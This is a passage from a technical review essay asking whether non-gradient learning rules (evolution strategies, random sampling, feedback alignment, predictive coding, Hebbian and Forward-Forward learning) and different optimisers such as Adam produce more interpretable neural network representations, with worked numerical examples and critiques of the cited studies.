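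This looks more like an effect of the objective than of evolution itself, because the plain genetic algorithm kept the usual order. It is also unclear what the conditioned networks had learned. The preprint's public reviewers asked whether the networks had only pushed all the items apart, without any structure. One reviewer also wanted a control that repeats the brief training and added noise without selection, to show how much selection contributed.

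### Language models tuned by evolution

Evolution strategies now work on large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to use one to adjust all the weights in models with billions of weights. Later studies compared the method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

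Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO for tuning a model with four billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 300 steps per task, the evolution strategy scored slightly higher than GRPO on all four. When they trained the model on the tasks one after another, for 100 steps each, the evolution strategy moved the weights a total distance of 173, while GRPO moved them 1.84. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with about 2% for the evolution strategy.

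Most of that larger movement seems to be noise. Hoy and colleagues derive that random drift alone should move the weights by about

√(α²dT/N)

after T steps. They used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, so 400 steps with d = 4 billion give 173.2, almost exactly the measured distance. Thirty trials are far too few to pin down a direction among four billion, so each step is a small useful movement buried in a large random one. The random part does little harm to the task, because most directions hardly affect it.

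Evolutionary tuning does affect other abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the evolved model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the same pattern in a smaller model. Evolution changed its weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO did, and its performance on an earlier skill dropped by about 10%. But when Hoy and colleagues gradually blended the weights of their two tuned models, accuracy never collapsed, so the models probably still share much of their internal organisation.

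These studies compare weights and outputs. No published work seems to have compared the neurons or SAE features of language models tuned by evolution with those of models tuned by gradients, so there is no direct evidence about which are easier to interpret. Scattered changes to nearly every weight would make the effects of tuning harder to trace, but they could leave most features unchanged.

Even a comparison of features would give little evidence of how those features first arose, because both methods start from a model that gradient descent has already trained. This starting point matters because good solutions are common around large pretrained models and extremely rare around untrained ones, as Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets*. They made random changes to the weights of pretrained models, kept the 50 best-scoring versions and let them vote on each answer. On many tasks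 this matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

A proper test would be to train a language model from scratch without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues have done this on a small scale, using up to 1,048,576 trial networks per step. Their recurrent model reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with plain SGD. Comparing the insides of these two models wouldn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because they also differ in architecture and number format. Comparing two copies of the same model, one evolved and one trained by backpropagation, would be more informative.

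### Guessing until a network fits

Random guessing lacks even the gradual improvement that evolution shares with gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. They used an image classifier with over 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training pictures from two classes. The training sets had to be tiny because larger ones are much harder to fit by chance. Flipping a coin for each label would get ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, but 32 right only about once in four billion.

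The guessed networks did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by SGD. Fitting the training pictures did not guarantee this, because the same architecture could also fit them while getting all 10,000 test pictures wrong. Chiang and colleagues explain the result with the "volume hypothesis", which says that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights. The result held only when comparing networks with similar training loss, calculated after rescaling the weights. Most guessed networks had a higher loss, and without this matching the SGD-trained networks would have done much better.

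Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we pick a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n examples. The randomly picked network's error rate on new inputs will be at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

A simple count shows where such a formula comes from. If a network five units wide sits inside one 100 units wide, each layer of the large network has 10,000 weights. The 25 weights inside the small network must be about right, and the 475 that carry signals into it from the other units must be near zero. The remaining 9,500 can take any value, so a random draw needs only 500 suitable weights per layer, which is the small width w times the large width W. That is still very unlikely, but a bad network that is wrong on a fraction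 t of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. With enough data, a random network that fits is more likely to be a good one than a bad one that fits by luck.

Researchers still dispute whether gradient descent adds anything beyond this. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that wider networks generalised better because of SGD, whereas the effect of depth came from the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved for a simplified model that guessing gets worse as width increases, until it is no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that guessing improves with depth when the model's units are linear. Their theorem about width covers activation functions such as tanh but not ReLU, so it doesn't contradict Madhow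 and Wang.

All of this work measures accuracy on new examples, not readability. The network in the counting example is accurate but hard to read, because 95 of the 100 units in each layer respond to arbitrary mixtures of their inputs and have almost no effect on the output. A reader would have to find the five that matter. The theorem doesn't imply that sampled networks look like this, but random sampling is most likely to find whichever kind of solution is most common. Do and colleagues estimated that orderly solutions become rarer as a network grows beyond the size it needs. If they are right, a large network found by random sampling would usually be disorderly, even though gradient descent played no part in finding it.

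### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Networks with random weights can still appear readable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of them. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token).

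To score a feature, they had one language model describe when it is active. A model then judged whether the tokens marked in various passages matched the description. In the largest model they tested, features from the trained and randomised versions got similar scores. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

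Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions, then a layer with weights W produces Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse features in new directions. The second is that random layers themselves make activity sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs had no sparse structure. They found some support for both explanations but did not settle which matters more in transformers.

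The features did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract things, but it stayed low in randomised models. The randomised models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, so they were easy to describe but involved little computation.

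SAE scores are therefore a risky way to compare learning rules. An evolved network might get a high score only because its features stayed close to the input tokens. A fair test would also score an untrained network of the same architecture and check what the features add beyond the identity of the current token.

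## Learning rules that do without backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates what each weight contributes to the error, whereas evolution and random guessing find good weights without doing so. It is hard to see how a brain could make this calculation, so researchers have looked for learning rules that use only signals a real synapse might receive. Some of these rules approximate the gradient, so there is little reason to expect very different representations from them. Others produce representations that look quite different, but they also train the network towards a different objective.

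### Random feedback

Backpropagation uses the weights twice, once to carry activity forward and once, in reverse, to carry the error back. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, write the backward step as

δₗ = f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Θₗᵀ δₗ₊₁)

Here δₗ is the error signal for layer l, Θₗ is the matrix of weights from that layer to the next, and ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns. zₗ holds the summed inputs to the layer's units, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each weight then changes by −η times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from.

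Synapses carry signals in one direction, so to run backpropagation a brain would need a second set of connections with exactly matching strengths. Feedback alignment removes this requirement by replacing Θₗᵀ with a random matrix that stays fixed throughout training.

In a network without activation functions, an input of 2 reaches two hidden units through weights w = (1, 0.5), so their activities are h = (2, 1). The output weights are v = (1, −1), so the output is 1. The target is 3, so the error is e = 1 − 3 = −2.

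Backpropagation sends back e·v = (−2, 2). The updates, before multiplying by the step size η, are (4, −4) for w and (4, 2) for v. With η = 0.05, the new weights are w = (1.2, 0.3) and v = (1.2, −0.9), and the output rises to 2.34.

Now suppose the random feedback weights are b = (0.5, 0.5). Feedback alignment sends back e·b = (−1, −1), so w changes by (2, 2). The second hidden weight goes up, although backpropagation would lower it. The output weights change as before, and the output rises only to 1.56.

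Nearly all of that improvement comes from the output weights. To a first approximation, the change in the hidden weights moves the output by

−η · e · x² · (v·b)

where x is the input and v·b = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂. At the start v·b is 0, so the random feedback doesn't help. After one step it is 0.15, and the next change to the hidden weights will reduce the error a little. This tends to happen in general. The feedback pushes the hidden activities in the direction −e·b, the output weights grow in the direction −e·h, and so the output weights drift into agreement with the feedback. Backpropagation has v·v in place of v·b, which can never be negative.

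Feedback alignment often works poorly in larger networks. Casnici and colleagues note that a variant that sends the output error directly to every layer scales poorly, especially in deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The direct Kolen–Pollack rule improves on this variant by learning the feedback weights, which makes it more like backpropagation. For the last hidden layer, the feedback weights receive the same changes as the forward weights, so the two sets become more alike.

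### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding began as a model of the visual cortex. In the version that researchers use for classification, each layer's activity gives a prediction of the next layer's, and learning reduces the total squared error of the predictions:

F = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖², with εₗ = φₗ − f(Θₗ₋₁φₗ₋₁)

Here φₗ is the activity of layer l, and εₗ is the part of that activity that the previous layer did not predict. During learning, the hidden activities first shift until F stops falling, with the input and correct output held fixed. The weights then change to reduce F further. Every change depends only on neighbouring activities and errors.

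In the example, we hold the output at 3. The hidden activities settle from (2, 1) to (2.67, 0.33), which raises the predicted output to 2.33. This leaves an error of 0.67 at the output and errors of (0.67, −0.67) at the hidden units.

In predictive coding, the hidden errors equal the output error times the output weights, as in backpropagation. But backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, while predictive coding uses activities that have since changed. If the target has only a weak influence on the output, the activities barely change, and the update approaches a scaled-down gradient. The update is exactly the gradient if the network holds its predictions and slopes at their forward-pass values while the errors settle.

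Casnici and colleagues show that in predictive coding, the error starts at the output and moves back one layer per settling step. When it first reaches a layer k steps below the output, the activities below have not changed yet, so the error is exactly γᵏ times backpropagation's, where γ is the settling rate. Updating each layer's weights at that moment, and rescaling the updates, would also reproduce backpropagation exactly. The factor γᵏ also explains why early layers learn slowly under predictive coding. With γ = 0.1, the error is 100,000 times weaker five layers below the output.

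Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, lets the network settle twice. The first time, the output is free. The second time, a small force of strength β pulls it towards the target. Each weight θ then changes by

Δθ = −(η/β) · (∂E/∂θ when nudged − ∂E/∂θ when free)

where E is the energy that the network minimises as it settles. In the original version, a connection grows stronger if its two units are more active together in the nudged state than in the free one, much as in a Boltzmann machine. The update becomes exactly the gradient as β approaches zero, provided that the network settles fully both times and the nudge does not tip it into a different resting state. The original version also needs connections of equal strength in both directions.

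The table gives the weight changes for the example, before multiplying by the step size. The equilibrium propagation entries use predictive coding's F as the energy.

| Rule | Change in w | Change in v |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 4, −4 | 4, 2 |
| Feedback alignment | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Predictive coding, fully settled | 1.33, −1.33 | 1.78, 0.22 |
| Predictive coding, target weighted by 0.01, changes divided by 0.01 | 3.92, −3.92 | 3.96, 1.92 |
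| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.01 | 3.88, −3.88 | 3.92, 1.90 |

From the same starting weights, the last two rules take almost the same step as backpropagation, so they should usually lead to similar representations. If gradient descent produces polysemantic neurons on some task, a close approximation to it probably will too. Feedback alignment and fully settled predictive coding follow backpropagation less closely, so their representations could differ more.

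### Hebbian rules and competition

On its own, a Hebbian rule makes the weights grow without limit and does nothing to make different units learn different things. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a Hebbian rule for units that fire in brief spikes. It strengthens a connection if the sending unit fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the sending unit fires just after. With typical settings, if the sending unit fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the weight increases by 0.003 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.0018.

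Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, solved both problems with a rule whose simplest form is

Δw = η · g · (x − (w·x) w)

The subtracted term keeps the weights bounded, and g makes the units compete. The value of g is 1 for the unit that responds most to the input x, slightly negative for a runner-up and zero for the rest. For example, if w = (1, 0) and x = (0.6, 0.8), the bracketed term is (0, 0.8). With η = 0.1, the winner's weights turn towards the input, becoming (1, 0.08). A runner-up with the same initial weights and g = −0.4 turns away from it, and its weights become (1, −0.032).

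They trained 2,000 hidden units this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without using the labels. Then they froze those weights and trained an output layer with labels and gradient descent. The test error was 1.52%, the same as for a network of equal size trained end to end with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the Hebbian network had an error of 49.25%, compared with 44.74% for the network trained with backpropagation.

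When the weights of the two MNIST networks are drawn as pictures, many of the Hebbian units show recognisable digits or strokes, while the other network's weights look speckled. But one Hebbian unit counts in favour of a 7 and against a 0, and another responds to both 2s and 4s, so the units do not each detect a single digit. Krotov and Hopfield call this code distributed. A reader can more easily see what pattern each Hebbian unit matches, but most answers still depend on many units.

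This is some of the best evidence that a network can be easier to read without being less accurate, at least on an easy task with one hidden layer. It isn't clear that the learning rule is the reason, because the Hebbian layer also learned without labels and so had a different objective. Krotov and Hopfield prove that their rule steadily increases a certain quantity, which gradient methods could also increase.

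Some of the speckle may be left over from the random starting weights. Pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always zero, and Krotov and Hopfield found large weights on them in the gradient-trained network. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so gradient descent hardly changes these weights. The Hebbian rule shrinks them through the term −(w·x)w, even when their own input is zero. Adding weight decay to gradient descent would also shrink them, so it would be a useful control.

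Other Hebbian networks also have sparse codes. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) describes a network with 30 groups of 100 hidden units, in which activity on MNIST was close to winner-take-all. If one unit wins in each group, about 30 of the 3,000 units represent each image. Competition between units helps make this code sparse, so the Hebbian updates are not solely responsible.

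In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026), Hebbian training concentrated the information needed for the task in a small share of the neurons and connections. Removing most of the weights without retraining reduced performance less in the Hebbian networks than in those trained by backpropagation. Someone interpreting a Hebbian network would have fewer connections to trace, but the pruning test doesn't show whether each remaining neuron has a single meaning.

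### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm of 2022 replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses positive data, such as an image combined with its correct label, and the other uses negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has its own objective, which is to have high "goodness" on positive data and low goodness on negative data. Goodness is the sum (or average) of the squared activities:

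G = Σⱼ hⱼ²

No error passes between layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as fitting a series of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one deep network.

Within a layer, the algorithm still uses gradient descent. For a ReLU unit, the slope of G with respect to the weight from input i to unit j is 2xᵢhⱼ. Positive data therefore strengthen a connection in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends, and negative data weaken it. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reversed version, trained to be more active on mismatched data, is equivalent to a Hebbian rule plus a network-wide signal that indicates which kind of data is being presented.

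Tosato et al. (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that Forward-Forward training can produce small groups of active units specific to one category. Networks trained by standard backpropagation did not typically have such groups, but networks trained by backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective could. This suggests that the objective is the main cause of the groups, which is consistent with the experiments on evolved modules.

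The objective favours sparse activity, probably because goodness is the sum of squared activities. Two units at 1 give a goodness of 2, while one unit at 2 gives 4. The update is also largest for the units that are already most active. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) derives conditions under which an update makes activity sparser. In a test with one layer of 2,000 neurons, most examples in a batch became sparser at most training steps, for both positive and negative data. But sparsity doesn't measure how meaningful the active units are. Because the input includes a label, a unit can become specific to a category partly by responding to the label.

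Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested single neurons more directly in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They trained three Forward-Forward layers on top of CLIP, an existing model that represents images and text. For each neuron they selected, one language model captioned the 20 images that activated it most and summarized what they had in common. Two models then judged whether the summary fitted each image, and it did for about 83% of the images, averaged over 430 neurons.

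The result is weak evidence about the learning rule. Tang and colleagues chose the neurons whose top images were most alike, and scored each summary on the same images it was based on. They didn't test whether the summary also fitted images that left the neuron inactive, so one as vague as "an object indoors" could score well. They also assigned each group of neurons to one broad category and trained it only on images from that category, which built in some of the selectivity. They didn't train the same layers with backpropagation for comparison. When they trained whole networks from scratch with their algorithm, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75.8%, against 87.9% for backpropagation.

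### Learning rules compared with human brain scans

Researchers can also compare learning rules by how closely the resulting representations resemble the brain's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different the responses to each pair of images are in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. It doesn't require matching neurons one to one.

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) used one small network with three convolutional layers and two ordinary layers. He trained it with each rule on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using five random seeds. The brain data came from three people who looked at 720 photographs during functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track blood flow. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and LOC is a later area that responds to objects.

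| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | RSA score, V1 | RSA score, LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The untrained network matched V1 better than any trained one. At LOC, networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP matched better than the untrained network, but the data were not sufficient to distinguish the learning rules from each other. All the scores are very small, and average image brightness alone scored 0.054 at V1.

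Leutenegger's second comparison, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), followed the networks through training and reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did. This result came from a programming error that let some layers keep adjusting to each batch of test images in the predictive coding and STDP conditions. With the error fixed, the similarity score fell by 0.040 under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation. The correction also showed that this version of predictive coding changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and never updated the third layer, so it provides little evidence about predictive coding in general.

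The V1 comparison used images 224 pixels wide, but the trained networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger found that the untrained network's advantage over backpropagation, which was 0.030 at 224 pixels, also vanished at 32.

A reanalysis in November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traced the original result largely to a choice about normalisation. Leutenegger had left in a pattern of brain activity common to all the images, so the scores depended heavily on how strongly each image drove V1 overall. Rescaling the network's units turned the 0.030 lead into a deficit of 0.011, although the lead survived under another measure of distance. The reanalysis also used a fitted linear formula to predict the brain responses from the network's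 activity. By this measure, backpropagation beat the untrained network for all eight people in a second set of scans, and in the original scans it beat the other three rules as well. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

Other comparisons don't give a clear winner. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024), backpropagation was the most accurate rule, while predictive coding was the most similar to human brain activity. The similarity scores were close, at about 0.81 for predictive coding and about 0.79 for feedback alignment. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) reports that an architecture inspired by predictive coding matched or exceeded established vision networks in similarity across seven visual areas. The architecture also showed strong similarity when trained with backpropagation, but versions that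 followed classic predictive coding more strictly did worse.

### Why brain similarity does not measure interpretability

A perfect brain score would not show that a network is easy to interpret. In the earlier code for discs, with one unit for size and one for brightness, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart both before and after the 45-degree rotation that mixes the two properties. RSA with ordinary distances therefore gives the readable and the rotated code the same score. Leutenegger's main measure, correlation distance, is also unaffected by any rotation that preserves the average activity of each pattern. In a layer with 32 channels, such rotations can vary by 465 independent angles. A fitted linear formula can also undo rotations. Cortical neurons often respond to mixtures of variables, so a closer match to the brain could even make single units harder to interpret.

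Leutenegger's examination of first-layer filters is the closest these comparisons come to a readability test. The filters showed patches of colour under all five conditions, and a measure of pattern regularity ranged only from 1.73 to 1.99, with wide overlap between conditions. This is weak evidence against a large effect of the learning rule, because first-layer filters are the easiest part of an image network to interpret and these had only nine positions each.

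The trained networks' accuracy ranged from 39% to 75%, so differences between their representations may partly reflect how much each had learned. The optimisers also differed between rules, and the networks trained with feedback alignment and STDP started from larger random weights.

Backpropagation also trained parts of the networks that were meant to do without it. It trained the final two layers of the predictive-coding and STDP networks, and set some of the normalisation values in the STDP network's convolutional layers. Leutenegger compared the first of those final two layers with IT, a higher visual area, and found no difference between the rules, but backpropagation had trained that layer in three of the four trained conditions.

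No published study seems to have used several of these rules to train one architecture to the same accuracy, on a task as demanding as language modelling, and then measured how interpretable the neurons or features are. Casnici and colleagues' larger networks are image classifiers with up to nine layers, far smaller than current language models. Researchers could already run a modest version of this test by stopping backpropagation at 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also using backpropagation to train a network on the Forward-Forward objective. They could then give every network's neurons the same blind description test, with an untrained network as a control.

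## What gradient descent adds, and how far it can be changed

Researchers can also keep gradient descent but change how they run it, for instance by using a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). This shows which difficulties come from the details of current training. Or they can keep the optimiser and change the network, to see whether gradient descent can produce an interpretable one at all.

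### Neurons shared by accident

Sharing neurons between features is efficient when neurons are scarce, but features can also end up sharing them when there are plenty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls the second kind of sharing incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random starting weights.

Their model resembles the toy model of superposition, but its m hidden neurons are at least as numerous as its n features. Each input contains exactly one feature, and training also penalises hidden activity. If Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k, feature i adds this much to the loss:

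(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|

The first term is small when the model reproduces the feature well, the second measures interference with other features, and the third is the penalty on activity.

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks all the weights at the same rate. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 to two neurons, and λ is 0.18. Leaving out a constant factor, the larger weight changes at a rate of (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18, and the smaller one at (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 − 0.18 = −0.06. The larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

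With m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the weaker one loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features keep the neuron. Each pair of features therefore ends up sharing a neuron with probability about 1/(2m).

With 256 features, there are 32,640 pairs, so a network with 256 neurons should have about 32,640/512, or 64, shared neurons. A network with 4,096 neurons, 16 for every feature, should still have about four. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results closely matched the estimate. By the same formula, the expected number falls below one only when the network has more than about 16,000 neurons.

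Once two features share a neuron in this way, nothing in training separates them. The loss is the same as if each had its own neuron, because no input contains both. The model therefore favours accidental sharing. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors, and further training might separate them. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism established in simplified settings.

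Gradient descent contributes to these accidents by strengthening whichever connections the random start favoured. But evolution with small mutations would probably do the same, since on average it follows the gradient.

### Eight clauses and sixteen neurons

A network trained on a small logic problem also mixed features within its neurons when it didn't need to. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) grouped 16 on-off inputs into eight pairs, or clauses, and trained the network to answer "true" if both inputs of any pair were on. The network had 16 hidden neurons, so it could have used a separate neuron for each clause and had eight left over.

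After training on 30,000 examples, the network instead represented each clause with a code of several neurons. In the run that Adler and colleagues present as representative, the code for the clause on inputs 3 and 11 consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The code for the clause on inputs 5 and 12 consisted of neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15, so the two codes shared neurons 6, 10 and 15. Neuron 4 responded to four different clauses.

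The network still works because the codes don't overlap too much. Inputs 3 and 11 together activate all six neurons of their code. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different clauses, share only neurons 0 and 4, and a neuron with a negative output weight cancels the weak signal from those two.

Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are so many of them. A rough count supports this. With 16 neurons, there are about 519 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron. If each clause can instead use any five neurons, there are 4,368 choices per clause and about 1.3 × 10²⁹ combinations. Even if only one in a billion of these worked, the working ones would outnumber the one-neuron codes by more than 200 billion to one.

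Nobody has tested this explanation on the network itself. If it is right, gradient descent is only partly to blame, because random sampling would also be likely to find an overlapping code. The objective may matter too, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, and several neurons can push the output further than one neuron with weights of the same size.

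The network was also easier to explain than you would expect from looking at its neurons. When Adler and colleagues sorted the weights by clause and set aside the neurons with negative output weights, the two inputs of each clause had almost identical weights. They could also recover the formula from the first layer's weights by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. With enough training data, this almost always gave the whole formula. It helped that they knew what kind of formula to look for, which researchers studying a language model rarely know.

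### Why Adam makes some axes special

The architecture of a transformer gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. Yet in large transformers, a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause and came to suspect Adam, which updates each weight by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

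Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about η however large its gradient is.

This makes the update depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. SGD changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam changes both by η. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.83 and −1.41, and Adam moves by η along each new axis. In terms of the original weights, that step changes the first by 1.41η and leaves the second unchanged. SGD would take the same step with either set of axes.

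Elhage and colleagues looked for special axes by measuring the kurtosis of the values in the residual stream. If features point in random directions, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million weights, the kurtosis was far higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 unusually large coordinates out of 1,280. Making the model's normalisation step independent of the axes didn't remove these large coordinates.

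Elhage and colleagues then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it. Kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3, and the models performed as well as those without the rotation. The large values reappeared along the axes that the layers used for their own calculations. When every connection to the stream had a different rotation, few large values remained anywhere. The special axes were therefore a side effect of training that the model did not need. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the Adam optimizer, because they had ruled out the other causes they suspected.

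Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested the suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a model with 12 million weights on children's stories. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed at about the bell-curve value with SGD and momentum (which averages recent gradients), although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

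In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to keep Adam's speed without its special axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the resulting step back. They compared it with other optimisers on a model with 130 million weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

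| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, eight times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

But Adam is not the only cause. All four models had a simplified normalisation step and a modified form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Kurtosis rose to 188 with OrthoAdam and standard normalisation, and to 323 with OrthoAdam and standard attention.

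Smaller adjustments to Adam also help. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that large values grew less when ε was 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. A larger ε makes Adam more like SGD, because weights with small gradients get a smaller boost.

It is less clear that Adam trains equally well without the usual axes. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained significantly worse after a rotation that mixed weights from across the whole network. OrthoAdam rotates each block of weights separately, which might explain its better result. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotations within layers also slowed the training of transformers, though they barely affected ResNet-50, an image network.

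A special axis is also not necessarily meaningful. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the input, so a reader can learn very little from seeing that they are large. They suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to any feature of the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features do line up with these coordinates, but none of these experiments tested whether the choice of optimiser affects how easily people can read the models.

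### Different optimisers, different solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, that researchers could choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it tends to find. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and optimisers that take different paths can end at different ones. If the loss had a single lowest point, all good optimisers would reach it and would differ only in speed.

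One example from Pascanu and colleagues concerns redundancy. A gradient shows the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights are 0 and the target is 1. Raising either weight alone to 1 would correct the error, but raising both gives an output of 2, which later steps must correct. They think this wasted movement spreads representations over more dimensions than they need. An optimiser that accounts for how weights act together, such as Shampoo, should waste less.

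Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the MNIST digits, one after another, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. Networks trained with Shampoo used fewer dimensions than those trained with SGD or AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and they forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues offer these results as illustrations, closer to thought experiments than to proof.

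*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The optimisers had to reconstruct a 40-by-40 table of numbers, built from only three patterns, using too few measurements to determine it. Infinitely many tables fit the measurements, and every optimiser found one. Adam's table had a relative error of 0.570 and contained the equivalent of 14.5 patterns. The table from a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights had an error of 0.201 and contained the equivalent of 5.4 patterns. Singh estimates that about 30% of the difference in error came from Adam's dependence on the axes, and the rest from its uneven scaling of weights.

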